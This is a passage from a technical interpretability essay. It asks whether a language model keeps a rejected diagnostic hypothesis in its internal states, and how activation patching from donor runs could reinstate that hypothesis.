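Rana then patched activations from the run without the instruction into the run with it. At layers 20 to 27, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 when the model had obeyed and lowered it by up to 0.15 when the model had disobeyed. Patches in early layers had no effect. Part of the late-layer result is automatic, because replacing the residual stream just before the output more or less replaces the output. The early-layer result is more informative because it indicates that the instruction starts to affect the answer position only in the later layers, so an earlier patch doesn't prevent those layers from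 applying it.

"Suppression" may also be too strong a word. Rana split the last layer's effect on the forbidden word between attention and the small network that processes only the current position. The small network raised the word's logit by 9.7 even when the model obeyed, compared with 12.4 when it disobeyed. Attention lowered it by only 1.2 and 0.8, respectively. Because probabilities must add up to 1, a word can also lose probability when another word's logit rises more.

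This experiment is an analogy for a dropped hypothesis and doesn't prove that models drop hypotheses in the same way. Its prompt tells the model to avoid a specific word, whereas nobody told the model diagnosing the outage to avoid certificates. The experiment also covers only one next word in one model, but a diagnosis takes hundreds of words. A model could avoid the word "certificate" at one token and return to the idea two sentences later, because the middle-layer states that favoured it remain in the cache.

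### It survives in earlier states that later tokens do not read

*Garden-path sentences*, which initially mislead the reader, are a good way to study whether an abandoned interpretation stays in the cache. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first read "the deer" as the object of "hunted", but "ran" shows that it is the subject of a new clause. As with a dropped hypothesis, one interpretation replaces another at a known word, although here the text itself rules out the first interpretation.

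Models form both interpretations before the text rules one out. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill". If a comma comes next, the bill is what the politician signed, and if "was" comes next, the bill begins a new clause. They used *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks that rewrite an internal state as a small number of active features, many of which a person can interpret. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, they found features for objects, subjects and the ends of clauses. Turning the subject features up and the object features off reversed the model's preference for the misleading reading, while doing the same to randomly chosen features had no effect.

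On the ambiguous fragments, features for both readings were active at once. More than half of the features for each reading fired, with average activations between 0.27 and 0.41. A probe for grammatical structure also gave both readings moderate probability in all layers but the last, where the probe worked badly. As Hanna and Mueller point out, these results show that the model represents both readings, but not that any part of it treats them as mutually exclusive.

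Hanna and Mueller then tested whether a model uses these features later. Gemma-2-2B answered questions about the completed sentences correctly 83.3% of the time for one sentence type and 70.9% for the other. The features behind its answers hardly overlapped with those that had distinguished the readings (0% and 0.2%), and changing the earlier features barely affected its accuracy. This is fairly close to a case where a hypothesis survives but the model doesn't use it. The evidence is incomplete, however, because the features they identified reproduce the models' preferences poorly. On a scale where 1 means the features fully account for the behaviour, those for Pythia-70m scored 0.20 for one sentence type and 3.48 for the other.

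#### What an abandoned reading does to later text

Ding approached the matter from the other end and measured whether the abandoned reading affects the next sentence. The experiments covered 24 models of 124 million to 70 billion parameters. After a garden-path sentence came a fragment with different words, such as "While the nurse washed the baby", and Ding measured how strongly the model preferred to treat the baby as what the nurse washed:

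$$L = \log P(\text{"While the nurse washed the baby,"}) - \log P(\text{"While the nurse washed, the baby"})$$

The two strings differ only in where the comma is. A higher $L$ means a stronger preference for the object reading. Comparing $L$ after different first sentences isolates the effect of the abandoned reading.

| Name | First sentence | Role of "the deer" |
|---|---|---|
| Garden path (G) | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | object at first, then subject |
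| Comma (K) | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | subject |
| Intransitive (N) | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | subject |
| Intransitive with comma (NK) | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | subject |
| True object (T) | While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. | object |

Comparing G with K alone would confuse the abandoned reading with the missing comma, and comparing G with N alone would confuse it with the change of verb. Ding therefore used a difference of differences:

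$$A_L = (L_G - L_N) - (L_K - L_{NK})$$

The remaining effect requires both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object, which is exactly when the model builds the object reading and then has to drop it. $A_L$ averaged 0.72 nats (units of the natural logarithm) over the 22 models in this test, so the garden path roughly doubled the odds of an object reading in the next sentence. This was 76% of the effect of T, where the deer is the object. $A_L$ was positive in all 22 models and again on 48 new sets of sentences, though the median on the new sets was only 0.36 nats.

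The effect might arise only because a missing comma indicates to the model that this writer omits commas. To test this, Ding replaced "the deer" with "they", which cannot be an object, and used that version as the comparison instead of the one with the comma. A contrast of 0.47 nats remained, so about two thirds of the effect depends on a noun that could have been an object.

#### Which states carry it

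The effect can be located because information in a transformer flows only from earlier words to later ones. The model computes its states for "the deer" before it reaches "ran", so these states are identical in the garden-path and true-object sentences. The states for "ran into the woods" come later and can encode the corrected reading.

In nine models, Ding replaced the states for "the deer" at every layer with those from the comma version of the sentence, in which the model reads "the deer" as a subject from the start. The model then recomputed the rest of the sentence. To process the next sentence, it used a mixed cache, with new states at either "the deer" or "ran into the woods" and the original states everywhere else. With new states at "the deer", an average of only 0.37 of the abandoned reading's effect on the next sentence remained, with a range from 0.01 to 0.71. The two largest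 models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, retained 0.01. With new states at "ran into the woods", all of the effect remained (1.01 on average). The abandoned reading therefore reaches the next sentence through the states at "the deer", which predate the correction.

The donor contains a comma that the recipient lacks, so the patch might carry information about punctuation as well as the subject reading. Ding measured the effect of the comma alone by applying the same patch between the two intransitive sentences, then subtracted it with a difference of differences. Ding also tried a second donor, the intransitive sentence without a comma, and this too left only 0.04 to 0.47 of the effect in the seven models tested.

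Another control replaced the states of "the deer" with states that carried the same object reading but came from a slightly different context that began with the sentence "It was a quiet morning". This left 70% to 111% of the effect, so the loss in the main experiment came mostly from removing the reading rather than from the overwriting itself.

Two results from Ding's removal experiments also matter for reinstating a reading. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, replacing the states only in the upper half of the layers did nothing, so the model uses this information in the lower and middle layers when it processes later text. Ding also tried shifting the states along a single direction that separates objects from subjects. In four of the seven models, this removed no more of the effect than shifting them along random directions. The reading apparently occupies more than one direction,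 so a single steering vector would miss part of it.

For the outage, these results make it plausible that a hypothesis persists after the model rejects it. They give less evidence about whether later tokens read it. In the garden-path experiments, later tokens did read the abandoned material, but for the narrow purpose of choosing the grammar of the next sentence. Ding also asked the models questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?". They often wrongly answered yes, but the sentences that produced the most wrong answers were not the ones with the largest effect on later grammar. A model can evidently use surviving content in one task and ignore it in another, so the certificate might influence the model's choice of words without ever being considered as a cause.

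#### Corrected statements

Grammar might be a special case, so Ding ran a similar test on facts. The text stated something and then corrected it: "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The model then had to continue "To confirm, the meeting is on". In a control version, Thursday was the day of a dinner instead. In eight of nine models, the odds of Thursday against Monday were roughly 2 to 10 times higher after the correction than in the control (0.6 to 2.3 nats). In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they were lower. Higher odds mean that the old value was more likely than a mere mention of the word would make it, though the model did not necessarily answer "Thursday".

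The old value often reached the answer by a different route from the abandoned reading. Ding blocked attention between chosen tokens and measured how much of the effect remained. In five of the eight models that showed the effect, blocking attention from the answer to the old statement left it fully intact, but blocking attention from every later token to the old statement removed most or all of it. Tokens in between, including those of the correction, had copied the old value and passed it on. In the other three models, blocking attention from the answer alone at least halved the effect, which suggests that the old value reaches the answer directly from the old statement. Puzzlingly, in one of these three, Qwen2.5-7B, blocking attention from every later token left the effect intact, although this should remove at least as much as blocking it from the answer alone.

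Ding predicted that replacing the old statement's states with states computed after the word "Mistake:" would weaken the effect, but it mostly didn't, and 72% to 108% of the effect remained in the eight models. A patch at the words where the outage model first discussed the certificate might fail in the same way if the states at later sentences already contain the information the model will use.

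The 200 test items all follow ten templates, including the meeting day. Most of the models were base models with no training in extended reasoning. Ding also chose the main contrast after looking at the first two models, though the new sentences and most of the predictions recorded in advance supported it.

### Later tokens read it, but something else outweighs it

A hypothesis can contribute to the model's output even if the model never chooses it as the answer. Contributions to the residual stream add up, so one can think of the log-odds of B (the certificate) against A (the deployment) as roughly a sum. Suppose that in the outage example the logs alone would give log-odds of −0.4, or about 60 to 40 in favour of the deployment. If the sentence "The cause is the deployment" then contributes −2.5, the total is −2.9, which matches the earlier example of 90% for A and 5% for B. The sum still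 includes all the evidence for the certificate, but that evidence would hardly show in the answers.

The garden-path experiments contain a clear case of such cancelling. Besides the preference for an object in new text, Ding measured a model's surprisal at "cried" in "While the nurse washed the baby cried", which is higher the more strongly the model predicts that the baby is an object. The abandoned reading seemed to change surprisal by only 0.05 nats on average, but patching revealed two opposite effects. Replacing the states at "the deer" lowered surprisal by 0.26 to 1.11 nats, depending on the model, so the old reading had been raising it. Replacing the states at "ran into the woods" raised it by 0.22 to 2.00 nats, so the resolved sentence had been lowering it, because the first garden path led the model to predict another.

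The text a model writes can even make an abandoned reading look lost when it still affects the model. Llama-3.1-70B continued fragments with an object 17.6 percentage points less often after a garden-path sentence than after its comma version, but many continuations imitated the garden-path sentence itself. Once Ding excluded those, object continuations were more frequent after the garden path in all 12 models tested. For the outage model, a low share of B among the final answers therefore does not show that B has stopped contributing, even if that share falls further as the reasoning goes on.

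Corrections also work by outweighing the old statement, not deleting it. When Ding blocked attention from the answer to the correcting sentence, the old value influenced the answer more in all nine models.

In these experiments the experimenter supplied the opposing text, but the outage model writes its own. Once "The cause is the deployment" is in the text, the model caches states for it as it does for any other sentence, and later tokens can attend to it as if it were another finding. Psychologists call the pull of a first judgment on later ones *anchoring*. How strong it could be here is uncertain, but in the grid-navigation study by Okcu and colleagues, inserting one sentence in favour of the second-choice move changed most forced choices, even when the model had seemed almost certain. A sentence favouring the leading option could presumably keep a choice from changing just as effectively.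 Ding also links the persistence of old content to earlier findings that models rarely retract their own wrong answers.

Attention blocking would allow a direct test in the outage case without a donor. The experimenter could let the model reach its conclusion, block later tokens from attending to that sentence, and resample. If the certificate's share rises from 5% to 35% while the disk's doesn't change, the conclusion was outweighing B. Blocking an unrelated sentence of similar length would show how much of the change comes from blocking itself. Because later tokens can relay old values, blocking the conclusion alone may not be enough. A model that has concluded "deployment" usually goes on to discuss the rollback, which repeats the conclusion in other words, so the experimenter would also have to block those sentences or stop the run before the model writes them.

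Another comparison could show whether it matters that the model itself stated the conclusion. The experimenter would move the same sentence into the engineer's message, as the engineer's opinion, and measure the certificate's share again. If the sentence lowers that share equally in both places, the model is responding to a claim in its context. If it lowers the share more when it appears in the model's own reasoning, the model is treating its earlier words as a commitment.

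### It is lost when the sampler picks a word

The remaining possibility is that the alternative is lost in sampling, without being suppressed or judged wrong. In the forking example from the previous section, the model had written "The most likely cause is the" and gave "deployment" a probability of 0.7 and "certificate" 0.3. If the sampler picks "deployment", the probability of "certificate" does not appear in the text. The next position starts from the embedding of "deployment", just as it would if "certificate" had had no chance.

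Part of the discarded option does stay in the model. Leaving out some rescaling, the key and value that layer $\ell$ stores for token $t$ depend on the residual stream as it enters that layer:

$$k_t^{(\ell)} = W_K^{(\ell)} x_t^{(\ell)}, \qquad v_t^{(\ell)} = W_V^{(\ell)} x_t^{(\ell)}$$

Later tokens can read these keys and values, so a preference for "certificate" that arises in the middle layers remains available to them. But the model converts the last layer's output into word probabilities and stores no key or value for it. Whatever a token first computes in layer 24 of 28 can reach later tokens only in the layers above, so they have few layers left in which to use it. If the choice between the two causes forms in the late layers, as the choice of the forbidden word did in Rana's experiments, later tokens would use little of the information about the narrow decision.

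One way to avoid the loss is not to choose. A method called Soft Thinking, which needs no training, gives the model a mixture of word embeddings as its next input, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\tilde{e}_t = \sum_k p_{t,k}\, e_k$$

Here $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of word $k$ and $e_k$ is its embedding. In the example, the next input would be 0.7 parts "deployment" and 0.3 parts "certificate". Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether a pretrained model uses such mixtures. They ran QwQ-32B on 500 competition mathematics problems and at regular intervals replaced one mixture with its most probable word. The internal states barely changed. Their average cosine similarity to the original states was 0.996, where 1 means the same direction.

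This evidence is weaker than it first appears because most mixtures were already close to a single word, with an average entropy of 0.18 nats, compared with 0.61 for a 70–30 split. The more even mixtures were typically between prepositions or punctuation marks, so the result is of little use for judging rare forks between two causes. It suggests that sampling discards very little at most tokens, so an experimenter should look for this kind of loss only where resampling shows a fork.

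To test more even mixtures, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B equal blends of randomly chosen words. According to the logit lens, the model's uncertainty about the next word stayed high until the last layers and then fell sharply. This fall grew steeper over the course of training, and it didn't occur in a copy with random weights. They conclude that training to predict the next word teaches a model to settle on one word. Blends of random words are very different from two competing diagnoses, and a confident final prediction doesn't prove that the middle layers had dropped any of the blended words. Still, an experimenter who feeds the outage model a blend of "deployment" and "certificate" can't assume that it will consider both.

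Changing the word itself is a cleaner test. The experimenter keeps everything before the fork, replaces the sampled word "deployment" with "certificate", and resamples. In the invented numbers from the previous section, this raises B's share from 5% to 80%, although every cached state before that word is the same. The model could therefore still have pursued B at the fork, and the choice of one word was enough to steer it away from B. But the swap also puts "certificate" back into the text, so it cannot show whether an internal state alone would have had the same effect.

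## Building the patch: source, place, time and strength

To bring the alternative (B) back without changing a word of the model's reasoning, the experimenter needs a state from a donor run, a rule for how much of it to copy, and a layer, token and moment at which to insert it.

### The patch formula

Written generally, the patch is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha P\,(x_{\text{donor}} - x)$$

Here $x$ is the recipient's residual stream at one layer and token, and $x_{\text{donor}}$ is the state from the donor run. $P$ is a projection matrix that keeps only the part of the difference lying along chosen directions, ideally those that carry B. $\alpha$ sets the strength. At 0 nothing changes, at 1 the state takes on the donor's value along those directions, and above 1 it overshoots.

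If $P$ keeps everything and $\alpha$ is 1, the formula reduces to $x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{donor}}$, the full replacement used in the Colosseum example. In the outage case, a donor run in which the model favours the certificate (B) probably represents the deployment (A) weakly, so full replacement would restore B but remove A. If the model then recommends renewing the certificate, the patch may just have copied the donor's diagnosis. Reinstatement has to restore B without removing A, so that the model can compare the two.

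In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) used the formula with $\alpha = 1$ in a small model that passes its state through the same four layers six times. The prompt gave a starting entity and ten relations, and the model had to follow the chain to its end using facts stored in its weights. Their $P$ covered the directions that distinguish one entity from another, 199 of the state's 768 dimensions. The donor state came from a chain that had reached a different entity but had the same relations left to follow. After the patch, the model gave the donor chain's final answer in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on when they patched. Full replacement achieved 84% to 99%. When the donor had reached the same entity by another path, the model kept its original answer in more than 99% of cases.

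This is good evidence that a patch can carry an intermediate result and little else. But a chain has one current entity at each step, and this $P$ covers all entities, so the patch replaces the old entity with the new one. A $P$ that covered all three causes of the outage would also copy in the donor's weak representation of A along with its strong representation of B.

Restricting $P$ to B's direction is not quite enough either, because the directions for A and B may overlap. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be unit vectors along them, and let $c = u_A \cdot u_B$. Moving the state along $u_B$ then also changes its reading along $u_A$, by $c$ times as much. The experimenter can prevent this by removing A's part from B's direction:

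$$u = \frac{u_B - c\,u_A}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}, \qquad P = uu^{\top}$$

The table uses invented readings and $c = -0.4$.

| State | Reading along A | Reading along B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient before the patch | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Donor, and recipient after full replacement | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Projection onto $u_B$, $\alpha = 1$ | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Projection onto $u$, $\alpha = 1$ | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Projection onto $u$, $\alpha = 2$ | 2.0 | 1.4 |

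The corrected projection doesn't change A's reading, but in this example it moves B only half as far, so it needs twice the strength. The same subtraction can also keep the third hypothesis (C)'s reading from changing. This correction is part of the proposal, and no published work has tested it on dropped hypotheses.

A's share of the answers can change even when the reading for A stays constant. The shares add up to 1, so A's must fall if B's rises and C's doesn't fall. A large $\alpha$ can also weaken A indirectly, because each layer rescales the residual stream before reading it, and a large addition along one direction shrinks everything else in proportion. A may also occupy more directions than $u_A$, as the abandoned reading did in several of Ding's models. After patching, the experimenter should check A with a separate probe.

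### Choosing a donor

Some donors *restore* a state that the run itself once had, and others *supply* something it never computed.

| Donor | What it brings | How the tokens line up |
|---|---|---|
| The same run before the loss | Restores the run's own earlier state | Earlier token to later token of the same kind, such as full stop to full stop |
| A sibling sample that still considers B | Supplies reasoning that the model could have done but this run did not | Identical up to the fork, then by sentence ends or stage of the diagnosis |
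| The same text read under another interpretation | Supplies a different reading of the run's own words | Token by token |
| A prompt that names B | Supplies B outright | Last token to last token |

#### The same run before the loss

Suppose the outage model wrote early on, "An expired certificate would also explain the failed connections." The experimenter could save the state at that full stop and insert it at a full stop after the commitment point. The early sentence's states are still in the cache, so the patch adds no information to the run but moves B to where the model is now working. The patch also copies whatever the earlier state held to prepare the model for its next words at that point. If the model never represented B at the early full stop, there is nothing to restore, even if some continuations ended in B.

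Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, show that a state can remain useful after such a move. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B 1,319 school arithmetic problems under two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one for the bare answer. They took the state at a single token of the written reasoning, put it into the last token of the bare-answer prompt at the same layer, and let the model continue. Without a patch, Llama answered 9% of the problems correctly under the bare-answer prompt, and Qwen 20%. For more than 99% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer. In Llama, these included all but six of the roughly 200 problems that the model had got wrong with written reasoning.

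"At least one" is a lenient standard, because the search covered every token at about half the layers, or thousands of patches per problem. Using one relative location for all problems gives a fairer figure. The best location in the first quarter of the reasoning recovered 71% or 80% of problems, depending on which of two generous length limits applied to the continuation. No single location in the later quarters recovered more than 24%. These figures cover all problems, including those where the reasoning had not failed.

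Patching in an early state may work even if that state doesn't contain the solution. It could just switch the model back to writing out its steps, which alone raises Llama's accuracy to 85%. Qwen's results also suggest this. Its patches succeeded most often at the final layer (35%), where a patch can change only the next word, so a good first word was apparently enough in many cases. In the outage example, an early state might likewise get the model listing causes again without restoring the certificate in particular, in which case the disk's share should rise too.

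#### A sibling sample

A sibling starts from the same prefix as the recipient but then pursues the certificate. It is more likely than the early state to contain a developed version of B, including which log lines support it. The sibling therefore supplies reasoning the recipient never did, although the model produced it from the same evidence. Some evidence favors staying close to the original case. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), activations from the same arithmetic problem had a stronger effect than activations from a different one.

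After the fork, the two texts differ in length and wording. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) therefore standardizes the closing phrases of the two reasoning texts to the same token count and format. Massoli and colleagues instead matched donors and recipients by how far along the chain a probe could read the entities. In the outage case, the experimenter could match the ends of the sentences where each run finishes discussing the encrypted connections.

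#### The same text under another interpretation

For this donor, the experimenter changes the prompt and has the model read the recipient's reasoning word for word. The changed prompt might say that certificates caused 60 instead of 30 of the 100 earlier outages. Every token of the reasoning then has a counterpart, much as "the deer" did in Ding's comma sentences.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, patched activations between two prompts that asked whether the writer of an anecdote had behaved badly. One prompt included the user's opinion that the writer was in the wrong, and the other didn't. The researchers ran the model on the same response under both prompts and exchanged its activations at the final question and at filler tokens such as line breaks. The exchange closed 16% of the gap between the two sets of next-word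 predictions in Gemma-4-E4B and 19% in a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. This was roughly 2 to 8 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens.

The patch moved the model in the right direction, but most of the gap remained. A prompt's influence is probably spread over many more tokens. Another difficulty in the outage case is that the shared text supports the deployment hypothesis, which may keep B weak in the donor run too.

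#### A prompt that names the alternative

The experimenter can also write "The certificate may have expired" into the donor's prompt. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) likewise uses a donor prompt that states a constraint the recipient's prompt leaves implicit. The donor's last-token state replaces the recipient's at the layer where a probe decodes the constraint best. The patch counts as specific only if it raises the difference in log-probability between the right answer and the tempting one by more than 1 nat where the constraint applies, and shifts that difference by at most 1 nat in a version without the constraint. In the outage task, the matched case where a log line shows that the certificate is valid could serve as the same kind of control.

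This donor contains B by construction, so it is useful for testing a patch location. If patching it in at a given layer and token has no effect, a weaker donor's failure there is little evidence about B. It is also the donor furthest from reinstatement, because the same patch might work in a run that never considered certificates.

### Estimating the directions that carry B

The simplest estimate is a *difference in means*. The experimenter averages the states from many incidents in which the model is considering an expired certificate, then subtracts the average from many in which it isn't. Any other difference between the two sets, such as the word "certificate" or the topic of encryption, also ends up in the result. Both sets should therefore mention certificates equally often, with some mentions ruling out an expired certificate.

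Averaging over many cases can also lose information that matters in a particular case. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the arithmetic experiments to 25 tasks. For each question, they averaged the reasoning states that had led to the right answer when patched in, and subtracted half the average of those that had not. They then turned the last state of the bare-answer prompt towards this direction once, before the model wrote anything. Mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen, no better than without the intervention.

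The large gain should be interpreted cautiously, because they used the right answers to sort the states. It shows that such a direction exists for most questions, but the model may have had no way of finding it. Similarly, building B's direction from states chosen because patching them in makes this same run end in B would nearly guarantee a positive result. The directions should therefore come from other incidents, even though that makes them less specific.

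*Probe directions* are an alternative. Massoli and colleagues took their probe's weight vectors for the 200 entities, subtracted the average vector, and let $P$ cover the span of the resulting vectors. This worked well in their model. But Mehrafarin and Konstas note that a classifier also uses its weights to cancel noise, so the weights need not point along the difference between the classes.

The third option is *sparse features*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using 30 million features that approximate parts of the model's computation. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This experiment swapped one concept for another,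 but an experimenter could activate the certificate features without suppressing the deployment features.

Features are easier to inspect than a single direction because a person can look at the texts that activate them, but they can also be missing. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they tested.

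All three methods require choosing how many directions to include. With only one direction, the donor contributes a single number, and the patch is little more than steering with a calibrated strength. Capturing the details of this outage, such as which connections failed, takes more directions, and each one added may bring in unrelated material. One compromise is to copy everything except A's directions. If the columns of $U_A$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, then $P = I - U_A U_A^{\top}$. I expect this patch to disturb the model more than one restricted to B, but the experimenter doesn't need to know which directions represent B.

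The experimenter should judge each choice of $P$ by its effect on the answers, using incidents set aside for the purpose, because resemblance to the donor is a poor guide. Im and colleagues trained one small network to reproduce the states that the other prompt would have produced, and another to reproduce the resulting predictions. In the DeepSeek model, the first network matched the states better but closed only 20% of the gap in predictions, compared with 48% for the second. In Gemma, the first network widened the gap.

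### Layer and position

The middle layers are a sensible place to start. If the patch is in too high a layer, the model has few layers left in which to relate B to the evidence, and if it is in too low a layer, later layers may suppress B again. The arithmetic experiments by Mehrafarin and colleagues give a rough guide. In Llama, 20% of patches in early layers succeeded, compared with 31% in middle layers and 30% in late ones, with the peak at layer 17 of 32.

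The choice of token can matter more. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had 14 models from three families complete rhyming couplets. A first line might end in "fright", and the donor was the same line ending in "fear". They patched either the last word or the line break after it and counted how often the second line rhymed with the donor's word. At the best layer, patching the last word succeeded 74% of the time in Qwen3-32B and 86% in Llama-3.1-70B, but it hardly worked in the smallest Qwen models. Patching the line break succeeded at most 7% of the time in 13 of the 14 models, even when they replaced the activations at every layer at once.

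Gemma-3-27B was the exception. Patches at the last word worked in its early layers but stopped working around layer 30, where patches at the line break began to succeed, reaching 63% at layer 33. The 63% is uncertain (95% interval 48% to 78%) because it comes from only five pairs of couplets, but the contrast with the other models is clear. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to resemble Gemma, since Lindsey and colleagues could change its planned rhyme only at the line break.

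Probe results would not have predicted this, because in the largest model of each family, Ma and Rui's probes could read the coming rhyme well from the line break, although only Gemma used it there. For the outage, patching wherever a probe detects "certificate" could easily target a token that the model doesn't use. A better approach is to use other incidents to test patches at several tokens, including those at the first discussion of the certificate, the ends of later sentences and the last token before the model continues. The last token is a good first candidate, because Mehrafarin and colleagues found that patches there shifted the output most.

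### Timing, repetition and cached states

The patch has to come after the commitment point. Before then, the model can still reach B, so a patch would prevent the loss of B instead of reversing it. But each later sentence about the rollback adds cached material in favour of A, so waiting for the written verdict makes the test harder than necessary. The end of the first sentence after the commitment point seems a reasonable place to begin.

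After the patch, the model needs to generate enough tokens to use the patched state. When Mehrafarin and colleagues allowed fewer than 25, only states that already contained the final answer could succeed. The early states that did best overall needed a longer continuation. A restored certificate hypothesis would need a few hundred tokens before it could affect the diagnosis.

A single patch can influence a long continuation because later tokens keep attending to the patched token's cached states. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) applies a patch once, while the model processes the prompt, and then has it generate a whole new response. The patched response can satisfy the instruction under study but break another one in the same prompt, which is another reason to track A and C as well as B.

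The alternative is to repeat the patch at every generated token. This helps if the effect fades, but it also prevents the model from dropping B again after considering it. Reinstatement is meant to let the model reconsider the certificate and still prefer the deployment. One patch is therefore the better default, with a short series of patches over perhaps 20 tokens as a second attempt.

Repeating the patch across layers multiplies the remaining difference from the donor along the chosen directions by $1 - \alpha$ each time. With $\alpha = 1$ the difference becomes zero, and further patches only correct what later layers change. With $\alpha = 2$ it changes sign, so a patch at the next layer would largely undo the first. Strengths well above 1 are therefore better used at a single layer.

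If the patch goes into a token in the middle of the existing text, the experimenter must also recompute the cached states of every later token, with the patch in place, to give B its full effect. Suppose the patch goes into the first sentence about the certificate, and the model has since written 300 more tokens. If the model continues from the cache of the unpatched run, new tokens can read B at the patched token, but none of the 300 tokens in between reflects it. Ding's mixed caches deliberately kept old states for most tokens, which is useful for tracing a route but gives a weaker test of reinstatement.

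Some software keeps no cache and reprocesses the entire text for every new token. With such software, a patch applied only once disappears after the first generated token, and the experimenter would mistake this programming error for a failed reinstatement.

### The procedure in the outage case

Suppose the outage model discusses the certificate in sentence 9 and resampling places the commitment point at sentence 14. The certificate's share of the endings has fallen from 30% to below 1%, even though there is no evidence against it. The procedure would then be as follows.

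1. On other incidents, estimate the directions for A, B and C at several middle layers. Remove the parts of B's direction that overlap with the other two, and build $P$ from what remains.
2. On the same incidents, find a layer and token where full replacement with a donor that names the certificate changes the diagnosis. Then switch to $P$ and raise $\alpha$ from 0.5 until B's reading matches its typical level while the model is still considering it. Fix all these settings before touching the test case.
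3. Save the donor state from the full stop of sentence 9 in the outage run.
4. Process the prompt and the first 15 sentences again, and apply the patch at the full stop of sentence 15. If the chosen token lies earlier, recompute everything after it.
5. Check with separate probes that B's reading has risen and that those for A and C have barely moved.
6. Switch the patch off, keep the patched cache, and sample 300 continuations up to a final diagnosis.
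7. Sample 300 more from the same point without the patch, and compare the shares of A, B and C and the log-odds of B against A.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 with a sibling, with the same text under the changed prompt, and with the prompt that names the certificate. Then repeat everything on many more incidents.

Step 2 limits the patch's strength because a patch that is too strong puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself. We can then learn little from its response about what it does with a hypothesis of ordinary strength. In one experiment, for example, Lindsey and colleagues had to apply six times the natural activation when they replaced Claude's features for "opposite" with features for "synonym".

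### Suppressing the leader instead

A variant of the experiment leaves B alone and weakens A:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \beta\,(u_A \cdot x)\,u_A$$

With $\beta = 1$ the reading along A becomes zero, and with larger values it changes sign. The patch needs no donor, so it cannot copy in the certificate.

Lindsey and colleagues did something close to this with a medical case. They described to Claude a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check. Claude suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active although the prompt never used the word, and features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were active more weakly. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely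 suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder.

Their poetry experiments gave a similar result. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote towards "habit" instead. They also activated a new end word ("rabbit" or "green") in 25 other poems, and the line ended in that word 70% of the time.

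The medical case is the closest published example of a model switching to a rival diagnosis after an internal intervention. Lindsey and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. It is a single case with textbook symptoms, and the model had not yet reasoned to a conclusion in writing when they intervened. The rival diagnosis was also still active at that point, so the model had never dropped it.

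In the outage case, suppressing A would test whether the leader is inhibiting B. If the model simply excludes the deployment and weighs the remaining causes correctly, it should diagnose the certificate 69% of the time and the disk 31%. That result wouldn't show whether B was already present, because the logs remain in the prompt and a model that had lost the certificate could infer it again from the failed connections. The experimenter should therefore measure B's reading before suppressing A, as Lindsey and colleagues could do by checking which features were already active. Suppression also removes the competition that reinstatement tries to preserve, since a model that turns to the certificate only once the deployment is gone may never weigh the two together.

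## Telling a restored hypothesis from a forced answer

Suppose 5% of the unpatched continuations end with the certificate (B) as the verdict, compared with 70% of the patched ones. This is weak evidence of reinstatement, because the patch may have made the model more likely to write "certificate" without making it weigh that hypothesis against the evidence.

Steering can change a model's answer without making it reconsider the question. In *Post-hoc Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, five models answered yes-or-no questions after writing out their reasoning. The steering direction was the average activation before the reasoning began in runs that ended in "yes", minus the same average for runs that ended in "no". Adding it during the reasoning often flipped the answer. In some flipped runs, the model made up a premise to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.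 In others, it stated the facts correctly but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. The steering also stayed on while the model wrote its answer, so part of the effect may come from directly raising the probability of the answer token.

A single patch that ends before the model continues avoids that direct push, but the donor state may still carry an answer instead of a hypothesis. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares steering signals that differ only in their source states, across three models and four families of tasks. Success depended less on whether the source text contained the desired behaviour than on what the model was about to do. A donor state from just before "The cause is the certificate" could therefore carry little more than the coming verdict. The state at the full stop after "An expired certificate would also explain the failed connections" is a safer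 source, since no verdict follows it.

### What to measure

The simplest measure is the *final answer*, the share of continuations that end in each of A, B and C. The same counts give the *log-odds of B against A*, $L = \ln(P(B)/P(A))$.

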